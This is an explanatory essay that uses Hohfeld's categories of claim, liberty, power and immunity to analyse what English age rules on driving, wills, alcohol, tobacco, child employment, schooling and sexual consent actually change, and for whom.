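# Liberties, Protections, Powers and Immunities as Separate Entitlements Acquired with Age

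## Hohfeld's four kinds of entitlement and what an age rule changes

Most legal systems fix an age of majority, now usually eighteen, and set other ages for particular purposes, such as driving, marrying, making a will, buying tobacco and answering for a crime. In everyday speech, people describe nearly all of these as rights. In England, a person gets the right to drive a car at seventeen, the right to make a will at eighteen and, until the end of 2026, the right to buy cigarettes at eighteen. Calling these all rights isn't wrong, but it obscures how different they are. Turning eighteen lets a person produce a legal effect, a valid will, that they could not produce before. For cigarette sales, the buyer's turning eighteen mostly changes what the shopkeeper may do.

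The usual way to tell such cases apart comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an American law professor. He argued in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) that lawyers used "right" for four separate things, and that bad arguments resulted when a writer switched from one to another. He published a second article in 1917 and died the next year without finishing the book he had planned, according to Ferris's review, *Fundamental Legal Conceptions by Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld*. Philosophers have since applied the scheme to morality, and it fits any party that might hold or owe something, including companies and, in recent proposals, AI systems.

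### The eight positions

If John has a claim that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay it, and if she owes the duty, he has the claim. Kramer uses this example in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* (2025) to show what Hohfeld meant by correlatives: two positions, held by two parties, each of which entails the other. Cullison's *A Review of Hohfeld's Fundamental Legal Concepts* (1967) describes them as one relation seen from each party's side. People who talk of a protection usually mean a claim together with the duty it places on others.

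A liberty is the absence of a duty not to do something. Someone who finds a shell on the beach, and owes nobody a duty to leave it there, is at liberty to pick it up. Nobody else has a claim that she leave it, and this missing claim goes by the ungainly name of no-claim. (Hohfeld himself wrote "privilege" for liberty and "no-right" for no-claim.)

A power is the ability to change somebody's position, one's own or another's. A householder who invites a neighbour in gives up her claim that he keep out and so gives him a liberty to enter. His exposure to that change is called a liability. The term doesn't imply fault or damages here, and the change may be welcome. An immunity is protection from somebody else's power. Civil servants whom an incoming government cannot dismiss have an immunity, and the government has a disability, meaning that it lacks the power to dismiss them.

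The table sets out all eight, with everyday examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*.

| Entitlement | What it is | What the other party has (correlative) | What the holder lacks (opposite) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | An entitlement that another do or not do something | Duty | No-claim | An employee's claim to her wages |
| Liberty | No duty not to do something | No-claim | Duty | Picking up a shell on the beach |
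| Power | Ability to change someone's position | Liability | Disability | Inviting a neighbour into the house |
| Immunity | Protection from another's power | Disability | Liability | A civil servant's security when the government changes |

A person with a liberty to enter a field has no duty to stay out of it, but may still have a duty to go in. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner who has contracted to go onto his own land has both the liberty and the duty to enter, but has lost the liberty to stay away. Cullison thought that readers misunderstood this term more often than any of the others because they took a liberty to mean a free choice between acting and not acting.

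Claims and liberties determine which acts the law requires, forbids or permits. Powers and immunities concern changes to those positions, and sometimes changes to other powers, as when an admiral relieves a captain of her command. A person who acts without a liberty breaches a duty, while an attempt to act without a power has no legal effect. A person can also have a power without the liberty to use it. If a landowner has promised Y not to sell to Z and sells to Z anyway, the sale is valid because he had the power to sell, but he has wronged Y because he lacked the liberty to do so.

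A person can have one kind of entitlement without having another. Hohfeld illustrated this with an example from the jurist John Chipman Gray. Suppose the owners of a shrimp salad tell X that he may eat it if he can, but do not promise to keep out of his way. X then has a liberty to eat the salad, because he wrongs nobody by eating it. But he has no claim against interference, because an owner who grips the dish so firmly that X can't get at it wrongs nobody either.

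Few liberties are as unprotected as that one. Kramer observes that any working legal system has to forbid assault and the other major kinds of mistreatment, so people's claims against those things protect most of what they are free to do. This protection is still a separate entitlement from the liberty, and it can have gaps.

### What to ask about a birthday

Hohfeld insisted on separating legal positions from the facts that bring them about, which he called operative facts. His list of the operative facts behind an ordinary contract includes an offer, an acceptance, and each party's having lived for a certain number of years. He also distinguished changes in legal position that follow from facts under somebody's control from those that don't, and used the word "power" only for the ability to bring about the first kind. Nobody controls when they turn eighteen, so a person whose legal position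 changes at that age has not exercised a power, but the legislature exercised one when it set the age.

An entitlement can also depend on conditions other than age. Section 77 of Ireland's *Succession Act, 1965* requires the maker of a valid will to be of sound disposing mind and either to have reached eighteen or to be, or have been, married. A seventeen-year-old widow of sound mind can therefore make a valid will, but nobody of unsound mind can, whatever their age.

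We can find out what an age threshold does by asking whose position changes on the birthday, which of the eight positions changes, and towards whom. Because the positions come in pairs, the change always affects at least two parties, and the one who gains the entitlement may not be the person whose birthday it is.

Each of Hohfeld's relations holds between two parties, so it matters towards whom an entitlement is held. His 1917 article broke rights that seem to hold against the whole world, such as ownership, into a great many separate relations. He called these "multital", in contrast to "paucital" relations such as those under a contract. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) quotes a later writer's illustration, in which a landowner has one claim that you keep off the land, an identical one against your mother, and another against the Bishop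 of Ely. An age rule may change thousands of such relations at once, or only the relation between a child and one guardian.

One of Hohfeld's examples involves an age rule, though he did not choose it for that reason. A Virginia statute made free white men who were at least twenty-one and not over sixty "liable to serve as jurors". When such a man turned twenty-one, he acquired a liability towards litigants and court officers, who could now impose a duty to serve on him. He had no duty until they called him up. Once he was over sixty, he had an immunity from the same people.

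### Driving, making a will, buying tobacco

A driving licence is a standard example of a liberty, since its holder no longer has a duty not to drive. The age rule restricts who can have a licence. As first enacted, section 101 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988* disqualified people from "holding or obtaining" a licence until they reached the age for the class of vehicle: sixteen for a motor cycle, seventeen for a small passenger vehicle, eighteen for a medium-sized goods vehicle and twenty-one for the largest. The current section, headed *Disqualification of persons under age*, has the same form.

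This is a disability. A separate rule forbids anyone of any age to drive on a road without a licence, and turning seventeen does not remove that duty. The seventeen-year-old instead gains a power in relation to the licensing authority. By applying and meeting the other conditions, she can oblige it to issue a licence, much as Hohfeld's traveller could oblige an innkeeper to take him in by asking for a room and offering payment. She gains the liberty to drive when she gets the licence. The older *Road Traffic Act 1972* prohibited under-age driving in one section and disqualified the same people from holding a licence in another, so reaching the minimum age removed both a duty and a disability.

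Under section 7 of the *Wills Act 1837*, no will made by a person under eighteen is valid. A girl of seventeen who writes out a will and has it witnessed commits no offence and breaches no duty to anyone. She was at liberty to write it, and physically able to, but the document has no effect. At eighteen she gains the power to make a valid will, and those who stand to inherit from her come under a liability, because she can now cut them out or put them in.

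Tobacco is the odd one. Until the end of 2026 the rule for England and Wales is section 7 of the Children and Young Persons Act 1933, *Sale of tobacco, &c. to persons under eighteen*. It makes selling to the under-eighteen an offence and contains no offence of buying. As far as this section goes, a boy of seventeen was at liberty to buy cigarettes all along, and what he lacked was anyone at liberty to sell them to him. On his eighteenth birthday every tobacconist's duty not to sell to him ends. The tobacconists gain a liberty and he loses a protection. (The duty never extended to uniformed boy messengers, whom the section exempts along with employees of the tobacco trade.)

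It is not obvious who holds the claim that matches the tobacconist's duty. Cullison read Hohfeld's duties as tied to civil liability towards a particular person, but the tobacconist faces a fine payable to the state. Kramer defines a legal duty more widely, as a requirement that makes some kind of interference or uncooperativeness impermissible, so the tobacconist can owe the duty to the child whom the rule is meant to protect. The wider definition is more useful for age rules because so many of them are criminal. However, it leaves the child with a protection that he can't waive, and will theorists and interest theorists disagree about whether to call that a right.

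The same section has a second threshold, at sixteen. A constable who finds someone "apparently under the age of sixteen years" smoking in the street must seize the tobacco, which is then disposed of. Such a smoker has no claim that the constable leave the tobacco alone, and is liable to lose it permanently. Because the test is apparent age, a seventeen-year-old who looks under sixteen may lose her cigarettes too.

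From 1 January 2027 the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* replaces the minimum age for tobacco sales with a fixed date of birth. Selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009 becomes an offence, however old the customer is. The duty falls on the seller, because section 1 makes the sale the offence. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes the first of these customers to reach eighteen as an adult who "can never legally buy a cigarette". Most people would put it that way, but the wording misplaces the duty on the buyer.

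Turning eighteen will still change this group's legal position on tobacco, but only by adding one duty. Under section 2, a person aged eighteen or over who buys tobacco on behalf of somebody born on or after the cut-off date commits an offence. Someone born in March 2009 will therefore become subject to this duty in March 2027.

### Blackstone's ages

The law has long granted different entitlements at different ages. William Blackstone, in book 1, chapter 17 of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), wrote that the ages of male and female "are different for different purposes". A boy could take the oath of allegiance at twelve. At fourteen he could consent or disagree to marriage, choose his guardian and, if his discretion was proved, leave his personal property by will. He could be an executor at seventeen and dispose of his land at twenty-one. A girl could "be betrothed or given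 in marriage" at seven and was entitled to dower, a widow's share of her husband's land, at nine. At twelve she could consent or disagree to marriage and, again with proof of discretion, bequeath her personal property. She could choose a guardian at fourteen and, like a boy, be an executor at seventeen and dispose of her land at twenty-one.

Nearly all the entitlements here are powers. Consenting to marriage, making a will, choosing a guardian and selling land all change legal positions. Someone too young who tried to do these things would in most cases have failed, but would not have committed an offence. Dower at nine is a claim. The oath at twelve is harder to classify, because "may take" could mean that a person had the power to bind themselves or that they could be asked to take the oath.

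The girl's entry at seven is the most revealing because she acquires a liability, although Blackstone's "may" makes it look like one more thing she can do. The verb is passive, and her elders do the betrothing. Her own power to agree or refuse comes five years later.

A child's power to choose a guardian at fourteen was limited, because a statute of Charles II let a father appoint a guardian, by deed or will, to serve until the child was twenty-one. A child whose father had done so could not choose. In Hohfeld's terms, the child had a power but no immunity against the father taking it away.

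In criminal law, children lost an immunity as they grew older. A child under seven could not suffer capital punishment, but that immunity had gone by fourteen. Between those ages, the law presumed innocence, but a court could convict a child who was able to "discern between good and evil". Blackstone repeats a report of a boy under thirteen who was hanged for killing his companion. The boy had hidden afterwards, which showed that he knew he had done wrong.

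English colonists took the pattern to America. The encyclopedia article *Law, Children and the* lists majority at twenty-one, marriage at twelve for girls and fourteen for boys, and criminal innocence below seven.

Blackstone called the age of majority "merely arbitrary", noting that it was eighteen in Naples and twenty-five in Holland, and that the French were not of full age for marriage until thirty. But he saw a reason for such rules: infants' "very disabilities are privileges", because they keep the young from harming themselves by improvident acts. Hohfeld's terms explain how a disability can also be an advantage. A merchant who bargained with an infant could not, as a rule, acquire an enforceable claim against him, so the infant's disability to bind himself gave him an immunity from being bound.

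Whether young people need the shelter of an age rule, and until what age, depends on their welfare and judgement. Hohfeld's scheme can't settle this, because it describes entitlements and does not justify them, but it can be used to find a missing step in an argument. Hohfeld criticised Lord Lindley's reasoning in *Quinn v. Leathem*, which went straight from a man's liberty to deal with whom he pleased to a general duty on everyone else not to prevent him. Whether such a duty ought to accompany the liberty was, Hohfeld wrote, "ultimately a question of justice and policy". The same step is missing when someone argues that because a girl of sixteen is free to do something, her parents have no power to stop her, or a shop has a duty to serve her. Each of these would be a further entitlement that needs its own argument.

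## Freedoms given to the young person and duties placed on others

If a girl born in March 2009 buys a can of beer and a packet of cigarettes in Leeds in December 2026, she commits an offence by buying the beer but not by buying the cigarettes. The shopkeeper commits an offence with each sale. When she turns eighteen the following March, she will be free to buy beer and the shopkeeper will be free to sell it to her. The shopkeeper will still have a duty not to sell her cigarettes, although she will still have no duty not to buy them.

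Most people would say that a seventeen-year-old isn't allowed to buy something, whether the law forbids her to buy it or forbids others to sell it to her. The simplest way to distinguish the two rules is to ask who commits the offence. If the young person does, she is under a duty, and reaching the age limit replaces it with a liberty. If only a seller, employer, recruiter or platform does, reaching the age limit frees that party from a duty, and the young person loses a protection while her own duties stay the same. If nobody commits an offence, as when a seventeen-year-old writes a will, the rule probably concerns a power.

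The table applies this test to rules for England and Wales in the *Licensing Act 2003*, the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933* and the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*.

| What the young person does | Does she commit an offence? | Who else does? | When the duties end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys alcohol | Yes | The seller, and anyone who buys it for her | 18 |
| Drinks alcohol in a pub | Yes | Staff who knowingly allow it | 18, or 16 for beer, wine or cider at a meal with an adult |
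| Buys tobacco, until the end of 2026 | No | The seller, and an adult who buys it for her | 18 |
| Buys tobacco, from 2027 | No | The seller, and an adult who buys it for her | Never, if she was born on or after 1 January 2009 |
| Buys a vape | No | The seller, and an adult who buys it for her | 18 |
| Works for an employer | No | The employer, and anyone else at fault | 14 for most light work; limits on hours last until school-leaving age |
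| Trades in the street | Yes | Her employer, if she has one | School-leaving age |

### Alcohol

Alcohol law places duties on both young people and others. Section 149 of the *Licensing Act 2003* makes it an offence for anyone under eighteen to buy alcohol or try to. According to the official notes on the Act, section 146 makes it an offence to sell alcohol to a child anywhere, no longer only on licensed premises. Under section 150, an under-eighteen who knowingly drinks on such premises commits an offence, and so does a member of staff who knowingly allows it. Turning eighteen therefore ends two of the young person's own duties and several that other people had because of her age.

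The young buyer faces a fine of up to £1,000, while the fine for someone who buys on her behalf has had no upper limit since 2015.

The exception for meals separates the liberty to drink alcohol from the liberty to buy it, which usually go together. At sixteen or seventeen, a person having a table meal with an adult may drink beer, wine or cider, and the adult may buy it for her, but she still commits an offence if she orders it herself.

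None of these offences covers drinking at home. The main age rule there dates from 1933 and makes it an offence to give alcohol to a child under five, except in illness or an emergency. The rule applies to the person who gives the alcohol, so it stops restricting parents when their child turns five.

### Tobacco

Until October 2026, England and Scotland differed on who committed an offence when someone under eighteen bought tobacco. In England, the offence was committed by the seller, or by an adult who bought tobacco on a child's behalf. In Scotland, under-eighteens who bought or tried to buy tobacco also committed an offence, and the police could confiscate tobacco from anyone under eighteen in a public place. Sections 54 and 55 of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* repealed both Scottish rules from 29 October. Scottish seventeen-year-olds therefore gained a liberty through a change in the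 law, before they turned eighteen.

The Scottish Government's *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2024) gave the reasons. Public health bodies had objected that the offence could criminalise young people addicted to nicotine, and enforcement agencies had found it hard to apply. Scotland kept its offence of buying alcohol under age.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers* (2026) confirms that the ban on sales based on the buyer's date of birth will cover the whole of the United Kingdom from January 2027. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024, updated November 2026) tells people whose birth dates fall under the ban that shops will never legally be able to sell them tobacco. This wording correctly places the duty on the shop.

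The offence of buying tobacco for somebody in the banned group applies only to buyers aged eighteen or over. The UK Parliament's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) give avoiding "the criminalisation of children" as the reason. A sixteen-year-old who buys cigarettes for a friend therefore commits no offence, but would commit one by buying the friend beer, because the alcohol rule applies to buyers of any age.

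The age of sale applies only to retail sales. The Scottish Government pointed out that a registered retailer under that age can still buy tobacco for trade purposes. Someone born in 2010 could one day run a tobacconist's and buy cigarettes from a wholesaler, although no other shop could sell her a packet.

Vapes still have an ordinary age threshold. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026) announced the wider ban on 29 October. This ban, too, places the duty on sellers.

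### Employers, recruiters and platforms

Section 18 of the *Children and Young Persons Act 1933* provides that no child "shall be employed" under the age of fourteen, before seven in the morning or after seven in the evening, or for more than two hours on a school day, with some exceptions. Section 21 makes the employer and anyone else responsible, "other than the person employed", liable to a fine. A thirteen-year-old girl who stacks shelves at nine in the evening therefore commits no offence, but her employer does.

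Section 20 uses a different verb, providing that no child shall "engage or be employed" in street trading. A child who does so is liable to a fine if she is at least ten, the age of criminal responsibility. A girl of that age who sells flowers from a barrow on her own account therefore commits an offence. A likely reason for the difference is that a child who trades for herself has no employer to prosecute. Councils can make byelaws allowing children from fourteen to trade in the street for their parents.

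These limits apply to any "child", meaning anyone who is not yet over compulsory school age. In England and Wales, that age ends for a whole school year at once, on the last Friday in June, rather than on each person's birthday. Employers' duties under these limits therefore end for hundreds of thousands of sixteen-year-olds on the same day.

Section 28 of the *Children’s Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* will replace the old section 18. It moves the evening limit to eight o'clock, drops the separate two-hour limit for Sundays, and requires a council permit for each child unless regulations make an exception. It does not change who commits the offence. When Hill Dickinson's *Laws regarding the employment of children to be revised* (2026) described the reform in May, the government had not fixed a starting date.

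Military recruitment is a clear example of a duty that falls only on the recruiter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* lists conscription among the things that nobody should do to children because they are children. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to conscript or enlist anyone under fifteen. "Enlist" covers volunteers, so an officer who accepts a fourteen-year-old volunteer commits a crime, while the boy commits none by joining. Ages of sexual consent also work largely by placing duties on the other person. *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027* (Self, 2026) reports a British plan to make platforms responsible for keeping under-sixteens off.

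### What a bare liberty leaves out

The seventeen-year-old smoker's liberty resembles the liberty to eat the shrimp salad in Hohfeld's example. We can call a liberty bare when no claims come with it, and protected when other people have duties that bar them from interfering with it. Even when the general law protects a liberty, usually no one has a duty to help the person exercise it.

The liberty to buy something does not oblige anyone to sell it. A pub can turn away an eighteen-year-old because it is full or about to close. In Scotland, shops that sell tobacco or vapes must have a policy of checking the age of customers who look under twenty-five, so a shop may refuse to sell them to a twenty-two-year-old who has left his ID at home.

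The part of the Equality Act 2010 covering shops and other services protects people against age discrimination only once they turn eighteen. A newsagent can therefore lawfully limit entry to two schoolchildren at a time. The children outside are at liberty to buy sweets but have no claim to be let in. The newsagent would need to justify treating pensioners that way. Turning eighteen adds a claim to a liberty the person already had.

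A bare liberty also places no duty on others not to interfere. Before the Scottish repeal, the power to confiscate meant that a teenager in a park had no secure claim to keep her cigarettes, even if she had broken no rule by accepting them from an older cousin. The repeal gave her that claim. England and Wales are about to make a similar change. The 2026 Act repeals all of section 7 of the 1933 Act, including the constable's duty to seize tobacco from smokers who look under sixteen.

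Parents are the people most likely to stop a young person from doing what the law allows. No statute forbids a fifteen-year-old boy to drink cider at home, but his mother may still forbid it. He owes the state no duty to abstain, but he may owe his mother one, depending on how far her authority over him extends at that age. The same applies to a paper round that the employment rules allow. When a newspaper reports that children can do something from thirteen or sixteen, it usually means only that the state no longer forbids it.

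### Does a ban on suppliers restrict the young person just as much?

A young person who wants a cigarette and can't get one may not care whether the duty that stops her is her own or the seller's. Insisting that she was at liberty to buy it all along can seem pedantic.

The objection is often correct about practical effects. The Scottish experience suggests that the police rarely enforce purchase bans, so a sales ban that shops obey may close off a choice more completely than a purchase ban does. Parliament also wants the sales ban to close off the choice, since the ban's aim, according to the NHS, is to create the country's first smoke-free generation.

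Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) calls paternalism impure when the state protects one group of people by restricting others, and discusses a ban on making cigarettes. Dworkin argued that such a ban can't be defended simply as stopping manufacturers from harming people, as a ban on pollution can, because smokers, unlike people who breathe dirty air, could choose to avoid the harm. If he was right, the government must still justify a sales ban to adults who would have liked to smoke, even though the ban places the duty on the tobacconist and leaves the customer at liberty. This objection has less force where the customer is twelve, since most people accept some paternalism towards children.

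It is wrong as a claim about legal positions. A woman born in 2009 will be able, at thirty, to smoke a cigarette that an older friend gives her from his own packet, or to buy a packet in any country whose shops may sell to her. Neither act is covered by the offence of selling tobacco or the offence of buying it for someone else, though both would be covered by a law that forbade her to smoke or to possess tobacco.

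The difference matters most for punishment. Helping or encouraging someone to commit a crime is normally a crime too, but *R v Tyrrell* (1894), a case about an under-age girl, held that Parliament could not have meant to punish the people an offence exists to protect. Under that principle, a boy who asks for cigarettes does not share the shopkeeper's guilt. The Serious Crime Act 2007 has a similar exemption from its offences of encouraging and assisting crime, and in child employment law the words "other than the person employed" exempt the child. The *Tyrrell* principle ought to cover an adult born in 2009 who buys her own cigarettes, since the ban exists to benefit people in her position, but no court has yet decided this.

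Whether the young buyer commits an offence also affects enforcement. Inspectors often catch shops by sending in a young volunteer to try to buy something. For alcohol, the volunteer would be committing an offence, so Parliament had to exempt anyone who buys at the request of a constable or a trading standards officer, as the official notes on the *Licensing Act 2003* explain. Tobacco law in England needs no such exemption because the buyer commits no offence. An ordinary young customer is also a more willing witness against a shop if buying was not an offence.

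Some of the sanctions would make no sense for a child. Under the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026*, an illegal sale of tobacco can bring a fixed penalty of £200, halved if paid within fourteen days, or a fine of up to £2,500 on conviction. A court can ban tobacco sales at the premises for up to a year if the seller has committed three such offences there within two years.

ASH Scotland (2024), an anti-smoking charity, told the Scottish Parliament that criminal liability should fall on those who produce and promote addictive products, not on those who consume them. This argument fits a fifteen-year-old who can't stop smoking better than one who carefully makes a false identity card. A seller who took all reasonable steps to check a customer's age has a defence, so a convincing card can lead to a sale for which nobody is punished under the tobacco offences, though other laws may deal with the card.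 A boy who uses one owes no duty under the Tobacco and Vapes Act, but his parents may still reasonably be angry with him.

### A claim with no liberty to decline

Schooling reverses the smoker's position, because the child has a strong claim to it but is not free to refuse. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, called this kind of right mandatory in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1978). The holder may exercise a mandatory right in only one way, whereas a discretionary right leaves the holder free to act or not. Article 26 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights likewise gives everyone the right to education and states that elementary education "shall be compulsory".

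In Hohfeld's terms, a pupil with a mandatory right to education has a claim that the state provide a school, a liberty to attend it, and a duty to attend it. The landowner who had contracted to go onto his own land likewise had both a liberty and a duty to do so. The term "mandatory right" therefore seems odd because it covers several positions, and listing them separately removes the oddity.

English law is less tidy than the philosophical example. Under the Education Act 1996, parents must ensure that a child of compulsory school age receives full-time education, at school or otherwise. If a registered pupil fails to attend regularly, the parent commits the offence. By the offender test, the truant looks like the smoker, because the law discourages her conduct by placing a duty on someone else. School is compulsory for her because her parents have authority over her and she cannot release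 them from their duty by saying that she would rather stay at home.

In England, the Education and Skills Act 2008 places a duty on young people themselves to stay in education or training from sixteen until eighteen, unless they reach a certain level of qualification first. This is almost exactly what Feinberg calls a mandatory right. When the duty took effect in 2013, ministers did not bring its enforcement provisions into force, so a sixteen-year-old who dropped out broke the duty but committed no offence.

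Anyone a statute names as an offender has a duty, but a young person may still have a duty where there is no offence. The offender test can therefore miss duties, so we also need to look for those that a statute states without a penalty and those owed to parents and schools.

### What a person loses at majority

Feinberg sorted rights by age in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Some belong only to adults, such as the right to vote. Others belong to adults and children alike, such as the right not to be hit. A third group belongs characteristically to children.

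Gheaus, in *Children's human rights*, gives examples of rights that children and adults share, rights that only adults have, and rights that only children have. Starving a child to death violates the same right as starving an adult. Few people object to stopping a child from taking a paid job or entering politics, though they would object to stopping an adult. Leaving a child to live on the streets without a guardian, or to grow up illiterate, violates a right that adults do not have. Gheaus concludes that, since some people die before they grow up, the adults-only rights are not universal, and the only rights that every human being has at some time are those of children.

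Feinberg divided the children's group again, into dependency rights and rights in trust. Children have dependency rights to things such as food, shelter and protection because they cannot provide these for themselves. Rights in trust are adult freedoms that others must save for the child until she can use them. In his example, someone who cuts off the legs of a baby too young to walk has already violated her future right to walk down the street. At majority, a right in trust becomes the adult liberty it protected, whereas a dependency right normally ends.

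Feinberg accepted that adults who cannot support themselves keep rights based on dependency. Blackstone had described a similar rule two centuries earlier, under which parents had to maintain children who could not work because of infancy, disease or accident, but owed nothing to the able-bodied. Modern child maintenance in Britain also depends partly on circumstances, normally ending at sixteen but continuing up to twenty for those still in school or a similar course.

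Other claims do expire at eighteen. Under the Working Time Regulations 1998, an employee who has left school but is under eighteen may not work more than forty hours a week, apart from narrow exceptions, even if she wants to. At eighteen the limit becomes an average of forty-eight hours, and she can agree in writing to exceed it. Her claim is now weaker, and she has gained a power to waive it. Whether this leaves her better off depends on how much she needs the money and how freely she could refuse if her employer asked her to sign.

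A child in the care of a local council can lose a lot when she reaches majority. Her care order ends at eighteen at the latest, and the council's responsibility to act as her parent ends with it. She loses what Gheaus describes as a child's claim to have other people take charge of her wellbeing, and she can't keep it by offering to postpone her adulthood. Parliament has made the loss more gradual by requiring councils to give many care leavers some support until twenty-one, and an adviser until twenty-five if they ask for one.

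## Ages of sexual consent

In England a young person can consent to sex at sixteen. A girl who turns sixteen gains the power to release a particular person, by consenting, from the duty not to have sex with her. Nobody gains a liberty merely because of her birthday, since everyone who had that duty the day before still has it unless she consents. People often say that an age of consent lifts a protection, but that description better fits the tobacco rules, under which the shopkeeper's duty not to sell ends when the customer turns eighteen.

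### Consent as a waiver

Giesinger (2019), in *Children, Rights, and Powers*, follows the philosopher David Owens in treating consent as the waiver of a right. A patient who agrees to have her teeth whitened releases the dentist from his duty not to touch them. Healey (2018), in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*, adds that consent cancels only a duty owed to the person who consents. If Y promises Z not to eat X's salad, and X then lets Y eat it, Y wrongs Z but not X by eating it. A separate duty to the person who consents may also survive the consent. A surgeon whose patient agrees to either of two operations still owes her a duty to choose the one better for her.

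Under English criminal law, the duty not to have sex with another adult depends on whether that adult consents. The *Sexual Offences Act 2003 Explanatory Notes* describe rape as committed without the other person's consent, by someone who does not reasonably believe that the other person consents. Below a certain age, consent makes no difference. In *G. v the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights quoted Baroness Hale, who described a child under thirteen as "legally disabled from consenting", even if the child fully understands and freely agrees.

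In Hohfeld's terms, a child has a claim against sexual contact but lacks the power to waive it, so everyone else has an unconditional duty to refrain from it. At the age of consent, the young person keeps the claim and gains the power to waive it, so other people's duty then depends on whether the young person consents.

Under the Act, a defendant who reasonably believed that the child was at least sixteen has a defence only if she had reached thirteen. Her agreement also has some legal effect if she is between thirteen and fifteen. Hyett points out in *We bid you be of Hope (Again)* that section 9 of the Act, which covers sexual activity with a child, seems to assume that a girl under sixteen can consent. A man who has sex with a fourteen-year-old who does not agree can be guilty of rape under section 1, and if she does agree, he is still guilty under section 9. In Healey's terms, her agreement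 may cancel one duty and leave another in place.

It is fair to say, as people commonly do, that the law lifts a protection when a girl turns sixteen, because the duty not to have sex with someone under sixteen ends on that birthday. But the duty not to have sex with someone who does not agree has no upper age limit. A woman of forty has the same claim as a girl of fifteen, so turning sixteen does not weaken a girl's claim to be left alone.

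An adult who persuades a fifteen-year-old to agree gains no permission, however hard he tries, but the same persistence might gain him permission once she is sixteen. Until then, her disability protects her from the effects of other people's persuasion, much as Blackstone's infant was protected from a merchant's bargain. She loses that protection when she gains the power to consent.

### Why her parents cannot consent for her

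Parents can consent to a child's operation but not to anyone's sexual contact with the child. Both cases involve the child's right to bodily integrity, so the difference must lie in the parents' power over that right. Giesinger explains the difference by parents' duties. Parents hold proxy powers so that they can look after the child, and may use them only for that purpose.

An adult may refuse life-saving treatment for herself, but she has a duty to accept it for her child, and the authorities will override her if she doesn't. Parents also cannot consent to anything that would cause the child significant harm. This includes sexual contact with an adult, so neither the child nor the parents can waive the child's claim against it. The child's disability covers only certain acts. She can let a friend into her bedroom or allow a relative to hug her, and in doing so she waives her rights to privacy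 and to control over her own body.

Harm may not fully explain why parents lack the power to consent to sex on a child's behalf. Section 27 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 prevents anyone from using the Act's powers to consent to sexual relations for an adult who lacks capacity, even if the relationship would benefit that adult. An operation can benefit a patient whoever authorises it, but sexual consent seems to matter only as the person's own decision, so nobody else could make it for them. If so, parents would lack this power even if harm were not in question. Section 27 also excludes consent to marriage, although English law once let a girl's elders betroth her at seven.

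### The girl in *R v Tyrrell*

Under the Criminal Law Amendment Act 1885, a man committed an offence if he had intercourse with a girl aged between thirteen and sixteen. In *R v Tyrrell* (1894), a girl of that age was convicted of helping a man to commit this offence upon herself and of inciting him to do it, but the appeal court quashed both convictions. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R v Gnango* (2011), Lord Coleridge reasoned that Parliament had passed the Act to protect girls "against themselves", and since the Act did not mention aiding or inciting, he would not read it as punishing them.

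Under the decision, the girl committed no offence by agreeing, so she was at liberty to agree, at least under the criminal law. But she had no power to make her agreement legally effective, so the man's duty was unchanged. A seventeen-year-old who writes out a will is in a similar position.

Exempting the protected person from liability can unintentionally prevent others from being convicted. In *R v Whitehouse* (1977), a father had incited his daughter, who was under sixteen, to help him commit incest with her. The Court of Appeal reluctantly held that he could not be guilty of inciting a crime, because under *Tyrrell* she would not have committed one. Parliament created a new offence the same year to close the gap.

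*Gnango* shows the limits of the exemption. A youth of seventeen and another gunman fired at each other in a London car park, and the other man's bullet killed a passer-by. The Court had to decide, among other questions, whether the youth could be an accomplice to an attempt on his own life. The lead judgment held that he could, since the common law has no general rule exempting a crime's intended victim, and the Court restored his conviction for murder. The judgment interpreted *Tyrrell* as a decision about what Parliament had meant by the 1885 Act. The girl in that case was exempt because the offence existed to protect people like her, and being its victim would not have been enough.

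Section 51 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007* exempts a person from the newer offences of encouraging or assisting crime only if they belong to the group protected by the offence they encouraged or assisted, and are the person against whom it was or would have been committed. The official notes give the example of a twelve-year-old girl who encourages a forty-year-old man to have sex with her, and who is exempt. A fifteen-year-old who encouraged him to have sex with her friend would not be exempt, although she belongs to a protected group herself.

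### When both people are under age

The *Tyrrell* principle works well when one person is protected and the other is not. Section 13 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 makes it an offence for a person under eighteen to do anything that would be an offence under the main child sex provisions if an adult did it, with a maximum sentence of five years. Baroness Hale noted that these provisions cover any sexual touching, however mild and however willing both parties are, and that both children "might in theory be prosecuted".

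*Tyrrell* is little help to such a couple. A prosecutor could charge the girl with her own offence against the boy, so he would not need to charge her with helping the boy commit an offence against her. Bohlander (2005), in *The Sexual Offences Act 2003 and the Tyrrell Principle: Criminalising the Victims?*, examined how well the Act fitted the older case.

In Hohfeld's terms, each member of a couple aged fifteen has a claim against the other and owes the other a duty, and neither can waive their claim. Ministers did not want the police to enforce these duties routinely. Lord Falconer told Parliament that where a relationship between minors was not abusive, prosecuting either of them was "highly unlikely to be in the public interest", and the guidance for prosecutors quotes him. This makes a prosecution improbable but does not give the couple a liberty. They are still in breach of their duties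 and have to rely on the discretion of police and prosecutors.

Prosecutors can also use that discretion to bring a charge, as they did in the case of G. In 2004, when G was fifteen, he had intercourse with a girl of twelve. She told the police that she had objected. She was later terrified of attending court, and the prosecution accepted G's guilty plea on the basis that she had agreed and had told him that she was fifteen. Neither was a defence to raping a child under thirteen. G spent about five months in detention before the Court of Appeal replaced his sentence with a conditional discharge. The House of Lords upheld the conviction by three to two, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint in 2011.

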